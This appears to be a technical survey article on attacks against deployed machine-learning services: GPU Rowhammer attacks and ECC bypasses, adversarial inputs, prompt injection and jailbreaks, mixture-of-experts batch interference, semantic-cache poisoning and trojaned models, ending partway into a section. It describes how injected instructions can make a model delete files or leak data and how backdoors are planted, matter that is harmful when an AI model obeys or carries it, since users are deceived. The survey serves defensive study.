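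Two useful flips out of eight is more than one would expect. If flips are equally likely to hit any of a weight's 16 bits and to go in either direction, the chance that a flip raises the top exponent bit is

$$\frac{1}{16} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{32}$$

Eight flips should then produce 0.25 useful flips on average, and the chance of getting two or more useful flips is about 2.4%. The researchers may have been lucky, or the flips may not be spread evenly. Seven of the eight fell on three of the eight bit positions in a byte, and six of the eight went from 0 to 1. With so few flips, it is hard to tell whether other A6000 cards would show the same pattern.

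### Page tables and the rest of the card's memory

Three attacks published in 2026 avoid having to place the victim's weights at a particular location in memory. They target page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. Each program has its own page table, so the same address in two programs refers to different physical locations. This keeps tenants on a time-sliced GPU out of each other's data.

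NVIDIA GPUs store their page tables in GPU memory, so Rowhammer can corrupt them. If an attacker flips a bit in one of their own page-table entries, one of their addresses maps to a different physical location. The attacker tries to make that location part of a page table. If this works, they can write any translations they like and reach any data on the card with ordinary reads and writes.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this on an A6000 with ECC off, while the attacker's and victim's programs took turns on the GPU. Unlike GPUHammer, their method works wherever the victim's weights are in memory, doesn't depend on the direction of a bit flip in a weight, and lets the attacker arrive after the model has loaded. An attacker with this access could change many weights precisely without affecting any other program.

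GPUBreach requires the attacker to steer page tables onto weak cells. This step depends on unified virtual memory, which lets the main processor and the GPU share one set of addresses. Some virtual-GPU setups turn this feature off, so the attack does not work on them. The researchers list the attack's effect on MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

Lin and colleagues showed what the access could do to a model by changing one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. They searched 5,436 branch instructions, using AlexNet as the test model, and found a suitable one in less than two hours. Disabling it reduced the accuracy of AlexNet and four other classifiers to about 0.1% without changing their weights. Running times changed by less than 7%, so the victim would see normal response times. Picking branches at random did not work, even after 1,000 attempts over 24 hours.

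GPUBreach's attack resembles FrameFlip, which also corrupts a mathematical library instead of a model. But FrameFlip's attacker can only target branches that a bit flip can reverse, while GPUBreach's can overwrite any instruction.

Lin and colleagues also used GPUBreach to read a language model's weights from GPU memory. This weakens Chen and colleagues' objection to DeepHammer, that attackers cannot know a private model's weights. An attacker who can read the weights can use the same gradient methods to choose which ones to change. However, an attacker with this much access has little need to minimise the number of bit flips.

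### From the graphics card to the host

The other two attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also tamper with page tables, and both take over the host, the computer that contains the card. A GPU can read and write parts of the host's main memory to exchange data with the processor. An attacker who redirects a page-table entry to main memory can use the GPU to change the operating system's data and gain root privileges, which give full control of the machine.

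Both attacks require the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, to be off. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), it is off by default in the BIOS settings, which a computer uses when it starts.

GPUBreach gains root even with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the main processor with high privileges, reads messages from the GPU in memory areas that the IOMMU still lets the GPU write to. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. They wrote false values to one of the shared memory areas and made the driver overwrite protected memory. The attacker must also learn where the operating system keeps certain data, which the researchers assume a separate leak can reveal. Afterwards the GPU needs a reset, which would interrupt any service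 on the card and might alert the operator.

An attacker with root on the host has roughly the powers of a malicious insider, and can alter the road-sign classifier's answers as they leave the server. The attack can also start on a single-user machine, for example if the user runs an untrusted program on the GPU. So a GPU without other tenants is safe from GPUHammer but not necessarily from these later attacks.

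### Thousands of times more flips

GPUHammer and its early-2026 successors caused few bit flips compared with attacks on main memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CCS security conference in November 2026, describes a way to cause far more. The memory has a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows. Earlier attacks evaded it by activating decoy rows as often as the rows beside the target, which wasted much of the available time. GPUThor activates the rows beside the target much more often than the decoys and still evades the defence.

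For each attack, the table gives the flip rate on an A6000 with ECC off, as collected in *GPUThor*, and the main effect its developers demonstrated.

| Attack | Flips per GB | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | accuracy of five classifiers reduced to about 0.1% |
| GeForge | 18 | control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | altered library code; control of the host with the IOMMU on |
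| GDDRHammer | 758 | control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | crashes and control of the host, even with ECC on |

Lin and colleagues also tested GPUThor on three other cards of the same generation. Extrapolating from four banks per card, they estimated about 73,000 flips per GB on an A4000, 75,000 on an A4500 and 378,000 on an A5000. The A5000's rate is close to the 550,000 per GB that researchers have reached in DDR4, a common type of main memory.

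More flips also make an attack faster. With GPUHammer's method, the full attack on page tables took 21.9 hours on the A6000, almost all of it spent looking for a suitable weak cell. GPUThor reduced this to 1.1 minutes. GPUHammer's method took only 6.9 minutes on the A5000, so attack time varies greatly between cards.

Lin and colleagues used GPUThor to cause crashes and escalate privileges, not to change a model's weights, so its effect on weights can only be estimated. If one flip in 32 raises the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, GPUThor's 114,488 flips per GB would include about 3,600 that do so. GPUHammer's rate would produce one such flip in every 2 GB.

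This could make a hit on the road-sign company's model likely rather than a matter of luck. A classifier with ResNet-50's 23 million parameters takes up about 46 MB in 16-bit format. At GPUThor's rate, an area of that size contains about 160 useful weak cells, compared with 0.02 at GPUHammer's rate. The attacker would no longer need to steer the model onto one particular cell.

The estimate is probably too high, for three reasons. An attacker can only hammer rows in their own memory, so weights in the middle of a large model may be out of reach. More than half of GPUThor's flips occurred when the victim rows contained only ones, so they went from 1 to 0, the harmless direction. GPUThor also counted flips over four data patterns, and a real model's weights would not trigger all of those flips. But even if only one in a hundred of the estimated cells were usable, there would still be 36 per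 GB.

### How ECC works and how it fails

All the results so far are for cards with ECC off. This is a realistic setting, because ECC takes up about 6% of the memory on this kind of card and slows programs by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rent out such cards with ECC off by default. The provider that supplied three of the four cards for GPUThor did not let customers turn ECC on.

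ECC stores a few check bits alongside each block of data. The hardware calculates them from the data when it writes the block and checks them against the data when it reads the block. Any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. A single flipped bit therefore leaves the block closer to the original than to any other valid combination, so the hardware can restore it.

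A small code with four data bits and four check bits shows what happens when more bits flip. It has 16 valid words, including 00000000, 11110000 and 11001100. Suppose the memory originally contained 00000000.

| Flips | Word in memory | Nearest valid words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000000 | 00000000 | hardware restores the original |
| 2 | 11000000 | four words, all two flips away | hardware reports an error it cannot correct |
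| 3 | 11100000 | 11110000 | hardware "corrects" to the wrong word |

Hardware that uses SECDED (single-error correction and double-error detection) treats three bit flips as one, changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction. The program then reads wrong data without warning, a failure known as silent data corruption.

NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code (ECC). Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they observed that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data, which hold eight 16-bit weights. An attacker therefore needs at least two weak cells in the same 16-byte block to defeat ECC.

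How often this happens depends strongly on the total number of flips. If N flips fall at random into M blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

$$\frac{N^2}{2M}$$

Ten times as many flips therefore produce a hundred times as many pairs. GPUHammer found 8 flips in four banks, which hold about 34 million blocks, so the chance of a pair was roughly one in a million. GPUThor found 57,247 flips in four banks of the same type of card, and the formula predicts 49 pairs. With ECC still off, the researchers counted 53 double flips. The formula also comes fairly close for the other cards:

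| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

In total, the four cards had 387 double flips and 2 triple flips. The match suggests that most double flips are coincidences and that GPUThor needed no special technique to place flips together. It also explains why ECC stopped the earlier attacks: their flips were too sparse to coincide, so the hardware could correct them one by one.

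### GPUThor with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, the one card in their own laboratory. Hammering four banks with ECC on produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three bits flipped, and the hardware changed a fourth and reported a corrected error, as in the small code above.

Detected errors mainly threaten availability. On this generation of cards, one such error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. The attack caused about one of these errors an hour. The researchers calculate that if a cloud provider takes 0.3 hours to recover a machine, an attacker could keep it offline for around 5.5 hours a day. Server cards from the A100 onwards can often confine the damage to the program that used the faulty data.

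An error that stops the program may not prevent the use of corrupted data, because programs on the card keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the hardware detects the error. This delay hardly matters for the road-sign classifier, which would go offline almost immediately, but it is a serious problem for page tables because an attacker can do lasting damage to the host in less than one millisecond.

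Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for an attack on page tables. Lin and colleagues used such errors to gain root access on a host with the IOMMU off. The silent corruption also worked with the IOMMU on, because the attacker's program did not crash. Finding suitable cells without setting off the errors took about four days, and the attack on the GPU's page tables took less than two minutes.

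The researchers assumed that the attacker was the only user of the card, which makes it easier to predict where data will be in memory. The experiment therefore shows that ECC does not reliably protect the host from a hostile program, but it does not demonstrate one tenant changing another tenant's model on a shared GPU with ECC on.

With ECC on, a 48 GB A6000 might have about 12 places where an attacker could silently ruin a 16-bit weight, compared with roughly 170,000 with ECC off. This assumes one silent corruption for every four banks, or about 96 across the card's 384 banks. Each corruption leaves four wrong bits in a block, and if those bits are spread evenly, the chance that one of them changes a weight's top exponent bit from 0 to 1 is about one in eight. The estimate depends on a single observed event, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, ECC seems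 to make silent damage to weights thousands of times rarer, and the attacker would again have to get the model onto one of a few places.

### Memory in data-centre GPUs

The A6000 and related GPUs use GDDR6 graphics memory. Many data-centre GPUs, including the A100 and H100, instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. There is much less evidence about these cards, which commonly run large language models.

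GPUHammer produced no flips in four banks of an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, another card with HBM. HBM is not immune, however, because researchers with dedicated test equipment flipped bits in HBM2, an earlier version, after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. The attacks may have failed because the memory is more robust or because its built-in defence works differently. *GPUHammer* also notes that the A100's memory has its own ECC inside the chips, which could correct single flips before anyone sees them. If so, an attack might still succeed if it produces enough flips for more than one to land in the same ECC-protected block.

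GPUThor caused no bit flips on several other cards with GDDR memory, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. However, it searched only 1 GB of memory on each card and used attack patterns developed for the A6000. Someone who studied a newer card's defences might do better, just as GPUThor did much better than GPUHammer on the A6000.

### NVIDIA's response

NVIDIA published a security notice about Rowhammer in July 2025, after GPUHammer. NVIDIA wrote that the GPUHammer researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). That was a fair account of GPUHammer, which produced only single flips. According to *GPUBreach*, the notice also suggests that several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

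The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice, and Google paid them a $600 reward. They reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep GPUThor confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish another notice.

The Hacker News reported on GPUThor two days after that date. By then, the July 2025 advice was out of date for at least the A6000. ECC still corrects the great majority of flips and blocks GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but it is no longer a complete defence. Operators who turned on ECC in 2025 and have relied on it alone since then should reassess their protection.

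### Software flaws and voltage drops

An attacker may be able to change a model by exploiting bugs in GPU code instead of weak memory cells. Lin and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers used buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its assigned memory, to take over GPU programs and tamper with models.

Flaws in the software around the GPU can give an attacker even more control. Cloud providers often run each tenant's program in a container, which has its own files but shares the host's operating system with other containers. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. An attacker running a malicious container could use the flaw to gain root access to the host and then reach other tenants' models.

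The following month, Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which many companies use to serve models. The flaws let an attacker take over the server remotely without logging in. The attacker did not have to be a tenant on the same machine, so the attack required much less access than Rowhammer. NVIDIA has released fixes for both products. Operators can remove such flaws with a software update, but weak memory cells remain until someone replaces the hardware.

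Some services run models on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits customers can configure themselves. Tenants who share an FPGA also share its power supply. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used an attacker's circuit that suddenly drew a lot of power, which made the voltage drop across the chip. This disturbed the transfer of the victim's weights from memory to the circuit that used them, so that some weights arrived twice and replaced others. The weights in memory stayed correct, so checking them there would not reveal the attack. The attack requires two customers on the same chip at the same time, but cloud providers have generally rented each FPGA to one customer at a time.

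## What can an attacker do with inputs alone?

Unlike a Rowhammer attacker, who must share the victim's machine, an attacker who works through inputs only needs to send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. Some attackers don't need an account, because they can leave the input where a customer will pick it up, such as on a road sign or a web page.

The attacker looks for an adversarial input, and for image classifiers there is usually one very close to any ordinary photograph.

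### Many small changes that add up

Researchers usually write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

x is the original photograph, t is its correct label, and δ is the change the attacker adds. L is the same loss that DeepHammer's bit search was designed to raise. The condition on the right means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", the attacker replaces t with that label and minimises the loss instead.

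A very simple classifier shows why a tiny ε can be enough. Suppose it receives colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values between 0 and 1 for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". The attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. If the average magnitude of the weights is 0.01, the score can shift by as much as

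$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{1}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \approx 5.9$$

An ε of 1/255 is the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so no pixel changes visibly. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a photograph with a 98% predicted probability of showing a stop sign has a score of about 4. But a shift of 5.9 lowers the score to −1.9 and the probability to 13%.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and every value moves one step up or down at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.015. This is why a classifier can work on grainy camera images and still fail on a crafted image that looks cleaner.

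Deep networks are not linear, but over a small range they behave roughly as if they were, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, describe the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

The attacker computes this gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, using one pass of backpropagation. Stronger methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim δ whenever it exceeds ε.

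### Attacking a model without its parameters

Computing the gradient requires θ, which a customer doesn't have unless the company deployed a public model. A black-box attacker can instead train a substitute model, find inputs that mislead it, and hope that they also mislead the real one.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits hosted by Amazon, Google and the start-up MetaMind. They sent each service a small set of digits, recorded its labels and trained their own substitute model on them. They then looked for the changes to the images that would most affect the substitute's answers, and sent the changed images to the service as new queries. After a few rounds, they crafted adversarial inputs on the substitute. With 800 queries, they misled Amazon's classifier with 96.19% of these inputs and Google's with 88.94%. Against MetaMind, they started from 100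 digits drawn by hand on a laptop, used 6,400 labelled images and reached 78.72%.

Papernot and colleagues trained the three victim models themselves, using the services' automated tools, so they did not break a product that other people relied on. They allowed ε = 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range, which leaves a digit legible but is easy to see. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, close to the linear example above and so an easy target. Still, the experiment showed that keeping θ secret is weak protection. The substitute for MetaMind's model classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original, yet most of its adversarial inputs transferred. On a road-sign classifier that the researchers ran locally, between 64% and 69% transferred.

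Transfer works less well when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite an earlier attack on a commercial service in which only 18% of targeted inputs produced the intended label. They estimated the gradient from the service's outputs instead of using a substitute model. They added random noise to the whole image, observed whether the target label's score rose or fell, and averaged the results over many noise patterns. Testing each pixel value separately would have taken 536,406 queries for a single gradient on the classifier they attacked.

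The number of queries depended heavily on how much the service revealed. With ε = 0.05 and a randomly chosen wrong label for each photograph, the results were:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| scores of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the service returned only some of its scores, the attack started from a picture of the target class and gradually blended in the victim image, while keeping the target label in the answer. When the service returned no scores, the researchers instead measured how well that label survived small random changes to the image, and used this in place of the score.

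One image-recognition service at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the attacker could see all scores, $113 with only the top score and $6,500 with only the label. Returning only the label would have raised the cost about 300-fold without stopping the attack. Ilyas and colleagues also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service trained by Google, label a photograph of skiers as a dog. They do not report how many queries this attack took, and it needed a larger ε of 0.1.

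### Reading the weights first

A co-located attacker can get better information than a customer can. Whether a weak memory cell flips depends partly on the data in neighbouring rows, so an attacker can hammer memory, see which of their own bits flip and infer some of the victim's. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used this in *DeepSteal* (2021) to leak the weights of 8-bit image classifiers from main memory. The attack doesn't alter the victim's weights, so an operator who compared them with the original file would find no difference.

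The attacker in this experiment knew the victim model's architecture and had about 8% of the training images, but never saw the model's outputs. Rakin and colleagues trained a substitute model consistent with the leaked bits and used it to craft adversarial inputs. The table shows the share of these inputs that the victim model still classified correctly, so a low figure means a successful attack.

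| Victim model | Architecture known | With leaked bits | All weights known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 62.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| ResNet-34, 10 classes | 63.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| VGG-11, 10 classes | 62.1% | 26.4% | 4.6% |
| ResNeXt-50, 100 classes | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 68.3% | 43.5% | 4.3% |

For the two ResNets with 10 classes, the stolen bits were almost as useful as full knowledge. Leaking them took 10.4 days. Stopping after 3.9 days helped the attacker little, since ResNet-18 still classified 54.8% of the inputs correctly. The traffic-sign classifier resisted the attack much better. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to its larger images, and if they are right, the method may be less useful against services that accept full-size photographs. They also tested only one machine, with old DDR3 memory.

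Stolen weights remain useful for as long as the company keeps the model, while a flipped bit is undone when the server restarts. An attacker who can hammer a server's memory for ten days may therefore have reason to steal the weights rather than flip the victim's bits directly. The attacker can then leave the machine, open an ordinary customer account and send adversarial inputs to any server that runs a copy of the model. GPUBreach, which can read weights from GPU memory when ECC is off, would give the same advantage without guessing missing bits.

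### How robust image classifiers are now

Researchers have known about adversarial inputs for more than a decade, and the best image classifiers still misclassify many of them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models that had undergone adversarial training, which includes adversarial inputs in the training data. All were tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack with ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 30 adversarially trained models averaged 73.12% on ordinary images and 46.69% under attack, even with a smaller ε of 4/255.

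The best ImageNet models do better than this average. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 1,000 images. The strongest, Swin-L, scored 79.7% on ordinary images and 62.3% under attack. Undefended models can score zero under attack, as the ResNets in *DeepSteal* did when the attacker knew all their weights.

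Hardening also lowers accuracy. The hardened models in Bunzel's collection were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The road-sign company would therefore get less accurate results on unaltered photographs, even if nobody ever attacked it.

These scores cover only changes smaller than ε, and an attacker may have no reason to stay within that limit. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two hardened classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made to expose a given classifier, its labels matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The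 search used the classifiers' output scores and no gradients, so an attacker could run it against a remote service that returns scores.

### Crafted prompts and hidden instructions

Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could change a pixel by 1/255. This makes gradients a poor guide to useful changes. But a language model accepts any text, so the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt and doesn't have to keep it close to an innocent original.

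*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to attack a model through its inputs. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the model's designer meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to make the model act against the user. For example, a recruiter may ask a service to summarise job applications, and one applicant may have hidden in his file an instruction to rank him first. The model receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's file as one input x, and may follow the applicant's instruction. If the service can use tools, an injected instruction may make it delete files or send private data to a stranger.

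Published test results for defences have been too optimistic. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 defences, including special instructions to the model and further training on known attacks. The developers had mostly tested them on fixed collections of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. When the attacker could study each defence and adapt to it, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the developers had originally reported rates near zero for the majority. Two defences that emphasise the user's own request let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

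Human attackers were the most successful. Over 500 people took part in an online contest, and they defeated the defences in every scenario the researchers set. With images, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial inputs far more reliably than people do. A defence for language models therefore has to withstand attacks devised by people as well as by programs, which makes it harder to test.

A rate above 90% may overstate how often real attacks on a service succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in some tests, knowledge of the model's internals. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and did not measure the resources this would take. They also tested each defence by itself, so a service that combines several may be harder to attack. The results are still a good reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against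 old prompts.

### Whose answers go wrong?

An adversarial input doesn't change the parameters θ, so it normally affects only the request that contains it. If a customer uploads an image of a doctored stop sign to the road-sign service, only that customer gets a wrong label.

An attack that uses inputs alone makes sense mainly when someone other than the attacker relies on the answer. A person who disguises a virus so that a scanning service classifies it as harmless deceives whoever trusts the scan. Jailbreaks are similar in that the customer who sends the prompt wants the answer, and any victim is outside the exchange.

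An attacker can make one change that works on many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, showed that adding the same faint pattern to photographs can change a classifier's label for most of them. Their program builds the pattern by going through a set of sample images, adding whatever is needed to move each one into another class, and trimming the total to the permitted size. With patterns limited to 4% of an image's overall magnitude, about 80% or more of the labels changed, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), reports that about 50% changed when the patterns were computed from only 2,000 images, and that the patterns often work on other models too.

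This reduces the work needed for an attack, but the attacker still has to get the pattern into each input. The model will misclassify an honest customer's photograph only if someone has added the pattern to it, perhaps through a tampered camera app.

An attacker who plants crafted material in third-party content doesn't have to submit it, because the victim does so unknowingly. The recruiter in the example above and the mapping firm that photographs a sign with misleading stickers on it are both honest customers who get corrupted answers. If a popular web page contains hidden instructions, many customers of many services may send it to their models on the same day. But requests that don't include the page are unaffected, and answers return to normal once it is gone.

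In both of these cases, the attacker's material is inside the request that goes wrong. Services that share more than θ between customers can break this rule. To save computation, a server often processes several requests together in a batch, and the formula y = f(x; θ) assumes that the other requests make no difference. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that they sometimes do. The sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model are called experts, and some designs limit the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that each expert accepts per batch:

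$$B_e = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

A batch of B requests with T tokens each contains BT tokens, and each token goes to k of the n experts. The factor C sets how many tokens an expert can take beyond its average load. If the attacker's tokens fill an expert first, it does not process the victim's tokens, and the victim's answer may change.

Hayes and colleagues tried this on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model with eight experts in each layer, two of which handle each token. With eight prompts of 12 tokens each, an expert received 24 tokens on average, and with C = 1.6 it accepted up to 38. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1. At first, the attacker's seven prompts sent 37 tokens to one expert and the victim's prompt sent one. After about 60 rounds of random changes, the attacker's prompts filled all 38 places, leaving none for the victim's token,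 and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

The researchers call this a toy setting, and the conditions were very favourable to the attacker. By default, Mixtral has no such limit and is not vulnerable, so they had to add one. The attacker knew the victim's prompt, supplied every other prompt in the batch and placed the victim's last. The model's probabilities for the two answers were also close to begin with, at 25.9% for "2" and about 20% for "1". The attack failed when C was 2 or more, or when the server shuffled the batch. The experiment shows that one customer's input can change another's answer, but an ordinary customer would find the attack hard to arrange.

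A shared semantic cache looks like a more practical target. It stores earlier questions and answers, and reuses an answer when a new question seems to mean the same thing. It compares questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent meaning. An adversarial input can fool this model too. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) presents CacheAttack, which adds text to the attacker's question until its embedding matches that of a question with a different meaning. A customer who later asks that other question receives the answer to the attacker's.

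How much harm this can do depends on how freely the attacker can choose the stored answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* describes the answer as under the attacker's control, but *LaCache* (2026) argues that the attacker controls the question fully and the answer much less. The service's own model writes the answer, so the attacker's question has to match the victim's question in the cache and also get the model to write something harmful. *LaCache* builds a defence on this constraint. But an accurate answer to the wrong question can still mislead a customer badly, such as when someone asks for the dose of one medicine and receives the dose of another.

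The attacker needs an account with a service whose customers share a cache and a good guess at what others will ask, but does not need to run code on the victim's machine. As with a bit flip in a weight, the damage can outlast the attacker's request and reach any customer who asks a matching question. An operator who checked θ would find no errors, because the wrong answer is stored in the cache.

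## How does a trojaned model reach a service, and what does it do there?

A trojaned model already contains the attack when the company installs it. Comparing the weights in memory with the model file would not reveal the trojan, because the file contains it too.

### Two goals in one formula

The attacker wants parameters θ′ that work normally on ordinary inputs but give a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. Averaged over a set of sample inputs, the task is

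$$\min_{\theta'} \; L\big(f(x;\theta'),\,t\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L\big(f(x\oplus\tau;\theta'),\,t^{*}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label t. In the second term, x⊕τ is the same input with the trigger τ added, and t* is the attacker's target, such as "speed limit". λ sets the weight of the second term. DeepHammer's bit search raises the first term, while a trojan's builder keeps it as low as an honest developer would.

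An accuracy test measures only the first term. If the road-sign company tests its classifier on 10,000 photographs and none of them shows a yellow square, the trojan has no effect on the score. Even if ten did, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many language models exceed, allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

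### Poisoned training data

The yellow square on a stop sign comes from an experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a company that sends a model's architecture to an outside trainer, gets the parameters back and accepts them if the model does well on the company's private test images. Because the company has fixed the architecture, the trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to encode the trojan in the parameters.

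Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the attacker's label and trained the model on all the images. The share of poisoned images played the same role as λ. As it rose, the trigger worked more reliably, but the model made more mistakes on clean images.

They began with a classifier of handwritten digits that was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was one bright pixel in a corner of the image, and they trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The models gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.91% of the digits with the trigger.

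For road signs, they used 8,612 American photographs in three classes and triggers about the size of a Post-it note:

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| none (honest model) | 90.0% | – |
| yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The model with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained model, a gap that doesn't show in the averages. A company that checked each class separately and had an honestly trained model for comparison might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the trojaned model labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

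Retraining the model for another task weakened the trojan but did not remove it. The researchers retrained the last layers of a trojaned American sign model on clean Swedish signs. The resulting Swedish model was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for one built the same way from a model without the trojan. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before retraining the model, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. Because the Swedish model had different classes from the American one, the attacker could cause errors but no longer choose the wrong label.

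### Retraining a published model

An attacker can also trojan a finished model that someone else trained. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) started from publicly available models and assumed that the attacker had none of the original training data.

The attacker derives the trigger from the model itself. They pick a region of the image, such as a small logo, and a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. They then use gradients to colour the logo so that this neuron responds as strongly as possible. In a face-recognition model, this raised the neuron's value from 0 to 107. An arbitrary logo worked poorly because it affected many neurons slightly but none strongly.

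The attacker also needs substitute training data, so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. For each person the model can recognize, the attacker starts from an average face and adjusts the pixels until the model classifies the image as that person with high confidence. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person, but it works for retraining. The attacker then retrains the later layers on each image with its original label and on a copy that has the trigger and the target label.

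| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Inputs with the trigger given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| speech recognition | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% |
| age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% |
| sentence attitude | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% |

In a fifth test, a driving model in a simulator steered off the road when it passed a billboard with the trigger. The whole procedure ran on a laptop and took about seven hours or less for four of the models and about three and a half days for the face recognition model.

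A loss of three percentage points might deter a careful buyer, but the attacker can hide it. Liu and colleagues added the public test images to the retraining data for VGG16, a photograph classifier. The trojaned version then scored 2.7 points higher on those images than the original, and it still assigned the target label to 99% of images with the trigger. A company choosing between the two by public test score would pick the trojaned one.

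This is the attack with which Yao and colleagues contrast DeepHammer. Liu's attacker still has to persuade the victim to install the altered copy.

### Whom the company has to trust

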